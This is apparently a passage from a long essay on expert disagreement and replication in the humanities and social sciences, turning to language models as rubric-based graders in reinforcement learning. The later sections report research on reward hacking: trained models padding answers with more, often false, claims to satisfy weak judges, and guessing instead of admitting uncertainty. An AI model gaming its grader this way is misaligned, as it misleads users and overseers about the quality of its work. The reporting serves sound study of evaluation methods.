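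These differences could go unnoticed because panelists used the same words. Nearly everyone valued originality, for example. But in an earlier paper, Joshua Guetzkow, Lamont and Grégoire Mallard (2004) found that humanists mostly meant a new approach by it, while social scientists more often meant a new method. A panel could therefore agree that a proposal on Weber was original without agreeing on why.

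The panellists Lamont studied followed informal rules. They deferred to whoever knew the field best, and they tried to judge each proposal by the standards of its own discipline. Lamont thought these rules helped them reach decisions they could regard as fair. Deference also makes a panel's agreement weak evidence that a proposal is good, because five people who defer to one expert provide only one independent opinion. Lamont did not test whether a second panel would have chosen the same winners.

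### Coding the same text

Researchers often "code" interviews or documents, which means labelling passages by theme or type. They usually measure agreement with kappa or a similar statistic, as do researchers who compare language models with human graders. A common rule of thumb is that the score should be at least 0.8.

Coders can fall well short of this even with a detailed codebook. Political scientists often use a database in which trained coders have sorted each sentence or part of a sentence in party manifestos into one of 56 policy categories. Slava Mikhaylov, Michael Laver and Kenneth Benoit (2012) had trained coders label the same extracts, found kappas of roughly 0.3 to 0.4, and recommended simplifying the scheme. Merging categories raises agreement but removes distinctions that some researchers wanted to study.

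Without a codebook, people have to find the themes themselves. In a 1997 study in the journal *Sociology*, David Armstrong and colleagues gave six experienced researchers the transcript of one focus group about cystic fibrosis and genetic screening. The six largely found the same basic themes but "packaged" them differently, connecting them into different accounts of what the discussion was about. Similarly, two historians reading Baxter might both find passages about work, riches and salvation but disagree about which theme explains the others.

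Coders often discuss their differences and then report much higher agreement. John Campbell and colleagues (2013) warned that a junior coder may give way to a senior one, so agreement after discussion means less than agreement between people who worked apart. The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke reject agreement as a measure of quality for the interpretive kind of analysis they practise, because it may only show that the coders have learned to read in the same way. Their objection is fair when the aim is a new interpretation, but much weaker when the researcher goes on to count the codes, because another coder would have produced different counts.

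### 73 teams and one hypothesis

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) examined how much room statistical analysis leaves for interpretation. They gave 161 researchers in 73 teams the same international survey data, and each team tested the hypothesis that more immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams had no reason to prefer one answer, since the study would report every team's results.

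The teams produced more than 1,200 estimates. About 25% showed a statistically significant reduction in support, 17% showed a significant increase, and 58% showed no clear effect. When the teams stated their overall conclusions, 61% rejected the hypothesis, 26% supported it, and the rest said that the data could not test it.

Breznau and colleagues then tried to explain the spread. A team's expertise in statistics or the topic and its members' prior beliefs about immigration barely predicted its results. They also coded 107 decisions that the teams had made, such as which countries to include, but these left more than 95% of the variation in the estimates unexplained. Each team's code and data still determine its estimate exactly, so a computer could reproduce it. The decisions explain little when listed separately, probably because the effect of each one depends on many of the others.

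Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses. The data contained two main measures of immigration and six of support for policies on jobs, healthcare, pensions, unemployment, redistribution and housing. Immigration might reduce support for unemployment benefits without affecting support for pensions. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had wanted to imitate the common situation in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it, not to find the best possible test.

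Engzell's criticism supports those who blame loose writing, because the original sentence didn't specify which policies it was about. But the decisions that Breznau and colleagues coded included the choice of outcome and immigration measure, so a more precise sentence would probably have removed only part of the spread. The percentages also exaggerate the disagreement. Maya Mathur and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that nearly all the estimated effects were small, whether positive or negative.

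This also happens outside social science. According to *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, a review of research practices, 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on a single set of brain scans, and no two prepared the scans in the same way.

*Investigating the analytic robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), by Balazs Aczel and colleagues, covers 100 published studies. At least five analysts reanalysed one claim from each study. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave nearly the same effect size as the original, but 74% led to the same conclusion and 2% to the opposite one. The analysts disagreed much more about the size of an effect than about its direction.

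### New data in the social sciences

The work by Aczel and colleagues was part of SCORE, a programme with 865 researchers. The Center for Open Science announced SCORE's main results in April 2026 in *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) covers another part of the programme, in which researchers tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. They either collected new data or found existing data that the original researchers had not used. Most of the attempts were large enough to be almost certain of detecting an effect as big as the original.

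About 49% of the papers replicated, meaning that the new result was statistically significant and had the same pattern as the original. Another 40% showed no significant effect, and about 10% showed a significant effect with a different pattern. The typical correlation fell from 0.25 in the original papers to 0.10 in the replications. Sociology was close to the average at 51%, but that figure is based on only 18 papers.

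Whether a result "replicated" is partly a matter of judgement. Tyner and colleagues compared 13 measures of replication success. The strictest, which requires the original effect to fall within the margin of error of the new one, gave a success rate of 28.6%. The most generous, which combines the old and new data, gave 74.8%.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as the same study. Suppose an American study from 2009 showed people a picture of President Obama. Someone repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' country. The right choice depends on whether the original claim was about Obama, presidents or leaders. If a replication fails, the original author can say that it tested a different claim, and may be right.

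Rerunning the original analysis on the original data should leave no room for such disagreement. For a third SCORE paper, Olivia Miske and colleagues tried to do this for a sample of 600 papers, but could get the data for only 24%. Of the papers they assessed, about half gave exactly the published result and about three-quarters came at least close. When nobody can reproduce a table from the author's own data, that usually points to a mistake or a missing record.

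### Replication in history and art history

Tyner and colleagues left out qualitative research. The philosopher Rik Peels and the methodologist Lex Bouter have argued since 2018 that scholars in the humanities should replicate studies too. If a second scholar independently reaches the same conclusion from the same or similar sources, that conclusion is more likely to be true. Social Science Space's *Replication in Humanities Just as Desirable as in Sciences* distinguishes three kinds of replication: reanalysing the existing data, collecting new data by the same method, and collecting new data by a modified method. Its example of a finding that later historical research has confirmed is that Augustine was influenced by Gnosticism but also departed from it.

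Sarah de Rijcke and Bart Penders argued in reply in *Nature* in 2018 that scholars should resist calls for replicability in the humanities. In their view, much of the humanities is a search for meaning, so a second reader who reaches a different interpretation has not exposed a failure. They also worried that funders would make replicability a standard for all research. *Crisis, Confidence, and the Limits of Replication* (Brown 2024) begins with a 2008 case in which the US Supreme Court split 5–4 over whether the Second Amendment protects a right to keep a gun at home for protection, although both sides had studied the same short text.

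One completed replication in history concerns an argument closely related to Weber's. In 1938 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that Puritan values had encouraged the growth of science in seventeenth-century England. The historian John Hedley Brooke examined this claim in *Science and Religion* (1991) and found it hard to test and mostly unconvincing. More than thirty years later, Hans Van Eyghen and others in Amsterdam repeated that part of his study. Like most historians, Brooke had not written down his method, so they reconstructed it from his text. He had counted likely Puritans among the early members of the Royal Society and looked at what individual Puritans wrote about science. The team reread his sources and added new ones, some about New England.

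Of 162 members old enough to have taken sides in the English Civil War, 85 had supported the king and 38 had supported Parliament, the side most Puritans favoured. This seems to count against Merton. But five of the ten most active members had supported Parliament, and Parliament's supporters were more common among those doing practical science, where Merton's argument is strongest. Nobody disputed the counts of 85 and 38, but there was disagreement about what they show. The replicators agreed with Brooke that the evidence doesn't show a special link between Puritanism and science, but thought some of it fitted Merton better than Brooke had allowed.

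Brooke had doubted that anyone could repeat a method that was partly tacit and had taken him years to develop. After seeing the results, he found some of his objections less convincing. The replication reminded him that he had omitted the Puritans of New England and the possibility that science spread because people were losing interest in religion. He also found that it wrongly attributed to him an emphasis on undoing sin through science. His hardest question is what a replication adds, since reviewers in the 1990s had already pointed out gaps in the book. One possible answer is that a reviewer checks whatever catches her attention, whereas someone repeating a study has to go through its sources one by one.

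Art historians have had a clearer success. *The attribution of two portraits of Rembrandt revisited* (Rulkens, Peels and colleagues, 2025) repeated a study from 1998–99 of two similar portraits, one in Nuremberg and one in The Hague. According to *A replication study in dendrochronology* (2025), which covers the tests on the wooden panels, the earlier researchers had attributed the Nuremberg portrait to Rembrandt and considered the other a copy. Rulkens and colleagues first followed the original procedure, then used newer technical methods and brought the paintings together for a structured meeting of experts. Both approaches supported the original conclusions, although the experts weighed particular evidence differently. The experts presumably knew the accepted answer, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement in a blind test would have been. The question also suited replication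 because whether Rembrandt painted a portrait has a definite answer.

### Hoaxes as tests of referees

Some critics of the humanities have tested journals by sending them nonsense. In 1996 Alan Sokal, a physicist at New York University, published an article in the cultural-studies journal *Social Text* that described physical reality as a social and linguistic construct and drew political lessons from quantum gravity. He then revealed that it was a parody full of deliberate errors. The hoax showed that the editors would print bad physics from a physicist whose politics they liked. It did not test peer review, because the editors had not sent the article to outside referees.

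In a larger hoax in 2017 and 2018, James Lindsay, Peter Boghossian and Helen Pluckrose wrote 20 papers with absurd or repugnant conclusions, often supported by invented data, and submitted them to journals in gender studies and related fields. One drew lessons about rape culture from supposed inspections of the genitals of nearly 10,000 dogs in Portland's parks. Another reworked part of a chapter of *Mein Kampf* as feminist theory. When journalists' questions ended the project, journals had accepted seven papers and published four of them, the hoaxers had given up on six, and seven were awaiting a decision.

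The hoaxers concluded that these fields would publish almost anything that suited their politics. Critics replied that the project had no control group. To show that gender studies is worse than other fields, someone would have to send equally bad papers to journals in those fields. Natural-science journals have failed similar tests. In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon submitted versions of a fake cancer study with obvious flaws to 304 open-access journals, and 157 accepted it. But many of those journals had poor reputations, and he didn't test subscription journals, so his result can't serve as the comparison the critics wanted.

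Referees also normally trust that authors collected the data they report. In a 2021 analysis of the 2018 project, the sociologist Mikko Lagerspetz found that the hoaxers did better with papers that claimed to have data, and worse at journals with a higher impact factor. The hoaxers had also revised their papers to follow the referees' advice, which Lagerspetz thought had blurred the line between a hoax and a serious paper. The acceptances still show that referees missed claims they should have questioned, such as one person examining 10,000 dogs, but they don't show how often this happens or where it happens most.

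Referees can also reject sound work. In 1982 the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci reported that they had resubmitted 12 published articles, under invented names and institutions, to the psychology journals that had published them. The journals recognised three and rejected eight of the other nine, often for serious flaws in method. The same journals had accepted those eight papers not long before, so either one of the two decisions on each was probably wrong, or the papers were so borderline that either decision was defensible.

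### Hayot on claims that others can assess

The literary scholar Eric Hayot argues in *Articles of Reason*, a chapter of his book *Humanist Reason* (2021), that claims in the humanities are more than opinions, even though experts agree so little. He starts from Weber's 1904 essay on objectivity in the social sciences. Weber held that a historian's questions come from what matters to her and her time, but that her answers should aim to convince anyone, including people from a very different culture.

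Hayot develops this into an account of truth. He defines reason as "a subjective procedure for producing objective, shareable knowledge". On his view, a claim counts as true only if a scholar can explain the claim and her method to others, who can respond in ways that may change it. If someone describes an experience only she has had, a listener can still come to understand it through her description and inferences, and may then show her something she had missed. Hayot thinks scholars already work this way, even those who say all truth is an expression of power. Someone who claims that a poem by Paul Celan teaches a particular lesson about grief hopes others will find the claim true, and offers reasons they can examine.

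This is a lower standard than agreement between referees. Two historians may draw different conclusions from the same Puritan diaries and both meet it, as long as each states her reasons and would change her mind if the other found better evidence. The standard excludes a scholar who says only people with her sensibility can see what a text means.

Hayot's account doesn't work as a definition of truth, however, because scholars can explain a claim to one another, revise it together and still be wrong, especially if they share the same training or fondness for a good story. A claim can also be true before anybody has managed to explain it. Hayot is more convincing about what scholars owe their readers. A historian who says Puritans worked hard out of fear for their souls has to give reasons that a sceptical colleague can examine, even though the truth of the claim doesn't depend on what historians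 can explain to one another.

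## Language models as graders

Experts have to examine a historian's reasons, and they are slow and often disagree. The problem is more urgent for AI companies, which train a model on a huge number of its own answers and need a grade for each one within seconds. Software can grade answers in mathematics and programming this quickly, but no comparable software exists for an essay on the Reformation, so researchers have looked for substitutes, most of which use a language model as the grader.

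### What a verifiable reward is

In reinforcement learning, a model typically answers the same question several times and a grader gives each answer a number, the reward. The training software then adjusts the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely. When the reward is verifiable, the grader is a program, V:

> V(answer) = 1 if the answer passes the check, and 0 if it doesn't.

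For a mathematics problem, V compares the final number with the known result. For code, it runs tests. For a formal proof, V can be Lean's kernel. A model can practise on millions of such questions without anybody reading its answers.

Outside formal proofs, V usually checks only the conclusion of an answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of grading by written criteria, points out that a reward based only on the conclusion carries no information about the quality of the reasoning. This would be a serious problem when grading history. A model that answers "yes" when asked whether Protestantism contributed to capitalism has a good chance of agreeing with any given historian, but the historian mainly wants to know the reasons for the answer. There is also no known result to check the "yes" against.

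### The probability of a reference answer

One substitute for V uses the model's own probabilities. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, start from questions for which somebody has already written a correct answer, called the reference. The model reasons about the question and gives its own answer. The software then replaces that answer with the reference and reads off how probable the model finds each token (a word or part of a word) in it. The reward is the average:

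> r = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Good reasoning should make the reference more probable. Some references are easy to guess without reasoning, so the software also computes the average with the reasoning removed, r′. The reward is the difference r − r′, or 0 if the difference is negative.

Multiplying the probabilities would be more usual, but one unexpected synonym could then make the reward very small. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 makes the product five times as large, while the average only rises from 0.54 to 0.55.

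Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on about 77,000 questions from several fields other than mathematics. Its average score on four tests of general reasoning rose from 44.9% to 56.1%. Training with an ordinary rule-based checker instead raised it to 54.7%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the new reward. Three of the tests are mainly about science or mixed subjects. The fourth, MMLU-Pro, includes some history and philosophy, but its questions are multiple-choice and the paper gives only one score for all subjects.

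The method would work much less well for an essay on Weber, because there is no single correct essay to use as the reference. The reward would be higher for reasoning that leads to whatever conclusion is in the reference, and even that might not happen reliably. Suppose the reference is 100 tokens long and includes the statement that Calvinism did *not* make merchants work harder. If a model's reasoning lowers the probability of "not" from 0.9 to 0.1 and leaves the other tokens alone, the reward falls by only 0.008, even though the reasoning now favours the opposite claim.

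### Rubrics scored by a model judge

Teachers who mark essays often use a rubric, a written list of criteria with a weight for each. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper published at the ICLR conference in 2026, turned rubrics into rewards. For each question, one language model writes 7 to 20 criteria, and another, the judge, decides which of them an answer meets. The reward is the weighted share:

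> reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. An essential criterion, with a weight of 5, is that the answer recommends about 150 milliequivalents. Another, with a weight of 4, is that it explains why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first. If a rubric has just one criterion and a program can check it, the formula reduces to V.

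Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, about 20,000 science questions. They compared training with rubrics to training in which the judge only gave each answer a mark out of ten. With rubrics, the model did up to 31% better on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors, and 7% better on a multiple-choice science test. These best results came from a version in which the judge read the rubric and gave one overall mark, not from the formula. In another experiment, removing the labels that marked some criteria as more important than others didn't make the results worse. The list of criteria therefore seems to have helped more than the formula.

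The trained model also scored higher when the model that wrote the rubric had seen a correct answer, getting 35.9% on 1,000 HealthBench questions compared with 32.0% when the rubric writer hadn't seen one. Comparing each answer directly with a reference, without a rubric, gave 31.7%. Historians seldom have a reference answer that specialists accept, so the 32.0% is probably the better guide to what rubrics could do for them.

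Medicine and science fall outside the human sciences. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), in which the model being trained is also the judge, used only HealthBench, a medical benchmark. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), by Zenan Huang and colleagues, includes what they call humanities tasks, but it mainly measured creative writing, emotional understanding and instruction following.

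### Rubric curricula

A model trained on a fixed rubric may stop improving after a few hundred steps. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by introducing the criteria gradually. They worked mainly on short stories, using a copy of the original model as the judge.

The judge doesn't give marks. It reads two stories and decides which is better on one criterion, such as whether the plot is coherent. A story's reward on that criterion is the share of the other stories it beats, so a story that beats five of seven others gets 0.71. Training begins with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps:

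> reward = ½ × (share of wins on the newest criterion) + ½ × (average share of wins on the earlier ones)

They chose 100 steps because, when they trained on one criterion for longer, the stories' overall quality peaked at around 100 steps and then declined, even though the stories kept getting better on that criterion.

The method relies on the idea that recognising a good story is easier than writing one. To test this, Motwani and colleagues had the model write several stories and pick the best. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, preferred the chosen stories to ones written in a single attempt, and the advantage grew when the first model had more stories to choose from.

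Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. On one creative-writing test, the trained model won 69% of comparisons when GPT-5.2 was the judge and 59% when Claude 4.5 Opus was. When Claude instead marked the stories against a rubric, the trained model scored slightly lower than the original. The method also improved the HealthBench score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for a fixed rubric.

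Fiction is closer to the humanities than acidosis is, but a short story doesn't have to be true, so a judge is right to prefer the more absorbing of two stories. If it prefers the more absorbing of two explanations of why Puritans worked, it may be committing the conjunction fallacy, as people did in the Linda problem.

### A rubric for an essay on Weber

Here is a short rubric for an essay on whether Weber was right:

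| | Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | States that, under predestination, nobody can earn salvation | 2 |
| 2 | Quotes Baxter accurately on work or wealth | 2 |
| 3 | Mentions that Jakob Fugger died before Calvin wrote about predestination | 3 |
| 4 | Reports that Weber denied that the Reformation created capitalism | 3 |
| 5 | Uses "spirit of capitalism" in the same sense throughout | 3 |
| 6 | Gives good reasons to think the pastors' teaching changed how merchants worked | 4 |
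| 7 | Draws a conclusion no stronger than its evidence | 3 |

A model judge can check the first four criteria by reading the essay, though it needs a copy of Baxter for the second. The other three restate the original problem. To apply criterion 6, the judge has to decide whether the step from Weber's third statement to his fourth is a good one, which is what historians have been arguing about. It will return a "yes" or "no" anyway, and the final reward won't distinguish its easy answers from its guesses.

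Suppose one essay states the four facts required by criteria 1 to 4 but has no real argument. Another argues carefully from merchants' diaries and meets criteria 5 to 7, but leaves out those facts. Both score 10 out of 20, though most historians would much prefer the second. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) discusses this weakness of adding up points. It uses a statistical model of the kind examiners use, and treats the whole pattern of criteria met as evidence about a single underlying quality. This assumes that there is one such quality, which is doubtful when members of a funding panel can't agree on what makes a proposal original.

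A judge can apply specific criteria more easily, but may still reward bad reasoning or penalize disagreement. Someone who blames loose writing and finds criterion 6 too vague could replace it with "cites a merchant's own account of why he worked" and "considers competition as a rival explanation". These are better criteria, and a judge could apply them, but an essay could meet the second and still dismiss competition for a terrible reason. To make the criterion even more specific, she would have to take sides. "Explains that Fugger showed only commercial daring" is easy to check, but an essay that counts Fugger as evidence against Weber would lose marks for disagreeing with her.

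The choice of rubric can matter as much as the choice of judge. *Rubricon* (2026) compares several ways of generating rubrics automatically. The best had an average correlation of only 0.43 with human rubrics across four sets of tasks.

### How well model judges agree with people

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with human graders on whether medical and scientific answers met particular criteria. The models had F1 scores of 0.79 to 0.81, about as high as human graders reach with one another. This suggests that a good model could apply criteria like the first four in the Weber rubric about as well as a person.

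Grading a whole piece of writing is harder. *RubriX* (2026) reports that three automated judges' overall marks for essays by English learners had correlations of 0.52, 0.59 and 0.65 with human marks. Those essays are easier to grade than a historian's, since the marks are for things like vocabulary and syntax.

In a 2024 study, Mike Thelwall and Abdallah Yaghi had GPT-4o-mini rate journal articles from 34 fields in Britain's national research assessment and compared its ratings with the average score that expert panels had given the authors' departments. The correlation was 0.78 in psychology and neuroscience but 0.08 in philosophy. They gave the model only titles and abstracts, and a department's average is a poor guide to the quality of any one article, so a current model that read the full text might do much better. But the gap between the fields is a good reason not to assume that a grader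 tested on medicine will also work for history.

Better criteria may help model judges agree with human ones. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) collects 2,593 human-written criteria for open-ended research tasks, some of them outside technical fields, and includes advice on writing rubrics that improve this agreement. Disagreement among experts still limits how closely a judge can match them.

### What judges get wrong

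It helps to divide a judge's score into three parts, as *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does:

> score = true quality + bias + noise

When a language model grades answers, random errors (noise) average out over many answers, but bias doesn't, because the model consistently gives higher scores for something other than quality. Known biases include higher scores for long answers, flattery, and statements that the answer meets the criteria.

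The order in which two answers appear also affects a judge's verdict. When Lianmin Zheng and colleagues swapped the two answers in a 2023 study, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. Newer models are probably more consistent, but in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), Tu, Wu and colleagues warn that the order of the options or the position of the instructions can change results by as much as the improvements researchers report.

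The evidence that model judges prefer their own style is more mixed. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 favoured its own answers somewhat more than people did, but had too little data to be sure. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that models that were better at recognising their own writing favoured it more. If model judges do have this bias, they might mark down a good history essay for not sounding like a model.

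One remedy is to use several judges. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same small model with five different judges, and the results differed noticeably by judge. Averaging the judges' scores was no better than using the best judge alone, but it helped to give more weight to confident judges and ignore answers on which the judges disagreed strongly. Ignoring such answers is sensible in medicine and science, where disagreement often means that one of the judges has made a mistake, but in history it could remove the most interesting essays from the training data.

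### When the score rises and quality falls

A grader's preference for long answers does more harm when training a model than in a classroom. Most students never discover their teacher's preference, but a model in training writes thousands of answers, and the software reinforces whatever raised the score. If adding two paragraphs raises the score more easily than improving the argument, the model will learn to add two paragraphs. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking, and it can happen with any imperfect grader.

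Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge, and had three stronger models check the judge's decisions. The weak judge's scores kept rising throughout training, while the stronger models' scores soon levelled off. Early on, the stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak judge had just begun to count as met. By the end they rejected 65%. The weak judge's most common mistake was to accept an answer that did only one of two things a criterion required. It also gave credit for claims that an answer only hinted at, or just for being on the right topic. A judge like this might decide that an essay meets criterion 6 because one paragraph mentions both Baxter and a hard-working merchant.

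A better judge made far fewer of these mistakes, but the trained model's answers still got worse. The three strong models preferred them to the original model's answers on 85.8% of questions when using the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when judging without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained about 1 point for completeness but lost 0.85 for accuracy, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for concision.

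The rubrics are a likely cause. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. The model learned to write longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were false. The Weber rubric has the same flaw. Its easiest marks are for mentioning things, such as Fugger, so a model trained on it would soon learn to mention them in every essay.

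The judges without a rubric were also models, so their verdict could also be wrong. But model judges tend to favour long answers, so it is stronger evidence that these judges preferred the shorter ones. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each version of the training only once, and they didn't test whether a rubric with more penalties would have prevented the decline. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to write long research reports, tries another remedy. It keeps writing new criteria in response to the model's latest answers and drops those that no longer distinguish between answers.

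### Why an imperfect grader can still be useful

A grader doesn't have to be right every time to improve a model. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, show why with a simple calculation. Suppose a grader accepts wrong answers with probability ρ₀ and rejects right ones with probability ρ₁. On average, a right answer then earns 1 − ρ₁ and a wrong one earns ρ₀. If the grader accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones, right answers earn 0.7 and wrong ones 0.2. Training still moves the model in the right direction, only more slowly. If the two error rates are known, the software can even correct for them:

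> corrected reward = (observed reward − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

In experiments on mathematics, training with such corrections worked almost as well as training with a perfect grader.

The calculation assumes that errors are random. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real errors can depend on what an answer contains, although their corrections still helped in tests where the errors weren't purely random. Random error is the main difference from the case of the medical rubrics, where the model could learn which kinds of answer the judge wrongly accepted. A grader that misjudged one history essay in four at random would still be quite useful for training, while one that was right more often but always accepted a confident story, sound or not, would teach the model to tell confident stories.

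Some of the successes are also hard to explain as reward hacking. Human annotators preferred the stories from Motwani and colleagues, and the science test used by Gunjal and colleagues has fixed answers, so padding a response can't raise its score. In *Autorubric* (2026), training a small model to follow complicated instructions raised its average rubric score from 0.756 to 0.795, while its answers became a third shorter. That gain is slightly overstated, because the same questions were also used to pick the best version of the model.

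Verifiable rewards have faults of their own. A rule-based checker may reject 12/36 because it expects 1/3. Cai and colleagues cite an analysis of a mathematics dataset in which more than 38% of the answers that such a checker marked wrong were right. Researchers can also overstate the gains from training. Tu and colleagues found that some published comparisons allow the trained model many attempts at each question and the original model only a few. In other cases, the training data may have included the test questions. When Tu and colleagues reran published models under standard conditions, several reported gains shrank or disappeared.

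They also found that trained models are less willing to leave a question unanswered. On one set of factual questions, DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered, while DeepSeek-R1, which had more reinforcement learning, left only 81. R1 was more accurate on the questions that both attempted, but did only modestly well on the extra questions it attempted. One would expect this if V gives 0 both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", because a guess then cannot lower the score. In history, "I don't know" is often the right answer, but a model that has learned always to guess will still give a reason when asked why most Puritans worked.

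## What is known about AI contributions to sociology and the humanities

A model that gives a reason whenever asked does little harm if its reasons are mostly good. Researchers have begun to measure how good those reasons are, and how well models transcribe manuscripts, rerun published statistics and write essays. The evidence is much stronger for tasks that can be checked against an answer key than for interpretation or theory.

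### History questions with one right answer

The Seshat databank records features of past societies from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* describes a test of 36,577 questions built from it. A question might be whether a certain kingdom had professional soldiers in a certain period, and the possible answers are "present", "inferred present", "inferred absent" and "absent". GPT-4-Turbo did best of the seven models, scoring 46% with the four answers weighted equally, compared with 25% for guessing. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the lab lists no newer ones.

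The answer key also contains judgements. "Inferred absent" means that the researcher who coded the kingdom concluded without direct evidence that something was absent, so a model can lose a mark for being more cautious than the researcher.

*On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces HistBench, a harder test with 414 questions, many about manuscripts, maps and inscriptions. More than 40 contributors, from research assistants to professors, wrote the questions. With web search, GPT-4o got 18.6% right and DeepSeek-R1 14.5%. When Qiu and colleagues gave GPT-4o tools for reading old handwriting, translating and searching scholarly literature, it got 27.5% right on the first attempt and 36.5% with two attempts.

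The scores are low partly because of how the questions were chosen. Each question was first tried on several models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and dropped if more than two could answer it without the sources. All the questions are multiple-choice or require an exact answer, such as a name or date, so a model can get the mark for a correct answer it reached by bad reasoning.

*Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (Hutchinson, 2026) compares five history benchmarks. Models scored far lower when the questions were unlikely to have been in their training data, when the questions went beyond Western history, and when the models had to write an answer instead of picking one. Hutchinson concludes that historical reasoning is still beyond the leading models. That may be too strong, because the benchmarks also differ in difficulty and scoring, and newer models have come out since.

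### Research questions about China's imperial examinations

The most detailed test of AI on historical research so far concerns the examinations China used to choose its officials for about 1,300 years. For *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had historians write 400 questions and a rubric for each, with an average of 27 criteria per rubric. One question is how inspectors at the entrance prevented cheating under the Qing dynasty. An AI model grades the answers against the rubrics and can deduct points for mistakes.

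Qwen3-235B scored 28 out of 100 on questions about terms, facts and historical reasoning, the best result among 18 models, most of which scored below 20. These scores may understate how well the models argue, because about 59% of the criteria are for organising facts, so an answer that makes a good argument from five facts can lose to one that lists fifteen. The prompt also affected scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 13 to 26 when asked for more professional work, and Kimi K2 reached 36, the highest score in any condition.

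Gao and colleagues also gave the test to about 20 history professors and doctoral students, some of whom could consult books. The best models came close to the historians on reasoning questions, but were much worse at defining terms and stating facts than the historians who had books. The models were answering from memory, and facts about Qing inspectors are rare online, which may explain why they struggled with facts even though facts are easier to check and to train on.

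The models were worst at weighing conflicting views. Most met 12% or fewer of the criteria for this, and none met more than 23%. But nearly all met almost every criterion for classical style when they wrote an examination essay. Gao and colleagues also found that most models failed to notice when a term's meaning had changed between periods, which is the kind of mistake Passeron would have predicted.

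This test doesn't cover the disputes historians care about most, because Gao and colleagues discarded questions that were too contested for stable criteria. DeepSeek-R1 graded the answers, and its marks had a correlation of 0.77 with historians' marks on a sample of 50, but it was also one of the models tested and came second. Factual errors can remain even after several historians have reviewed the questions. One sample question dates the 46th year of the Qianlong reign to 1749 instead of 1781, though the error may have been introduced in translation.

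### Transcribing and coding texts

Models are already very useful for transcribing historical documents, and historians can check a transcription letter by letter. RISE, a research-support group at the University of Basel, runs models on small sets of historical documents and compares the output with transcriptions and data that people have verified. In October 2026, the best scores out of 100 were 99 for advertisements in Fraktur, the old German typeface, 88 for fifteenth-century German manuscripts, and 61 for extracting data from printed lists of companies.

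The newest models don't always do best. For example, a Gemini model from 2025 leads on a set of wartime index cards. Scores can also depend heavily on the set-up, so a single trial can mislead a historian about how well a model works. In two runs within about a week, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 92 and 25 on the same set of meeting minutes, presumably with different settings.

An average score doesn't show which kinds of error remain. *The Cognitive Gap in the Archive* tested models on Chinese newspapers from the 1940s and found that Doubao recognised characters well but couldn't reliably follow the complicated layout. When GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could no longer follow the text, they made up passages that were plausible for the period but weren't on the page. A historian might well quote such a passage, because it is harder to notice than garbled characters.

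Social scientists also use models to label texts. In 2023 Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues found that ChatGPT matched trained assistants' labels for tweets and news articles more often than paid crowd workers did. But labelling errors that look small can change a study's result. In "Large Language Model Hacking" (2025), Joachim Baumann and colleagues had 18 models redo 37 labelling tasks from published social science, then tested hypotheses on the labels. For about one hypothesis in three, labels from the strongest models led to a different conclusion than human labels did.

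They counted each such difference as the model's mistake. But trained coders of party manifestos often disagree, so a second team of people would presumably have changed some of the conclusions too.

### Rerunning published studies

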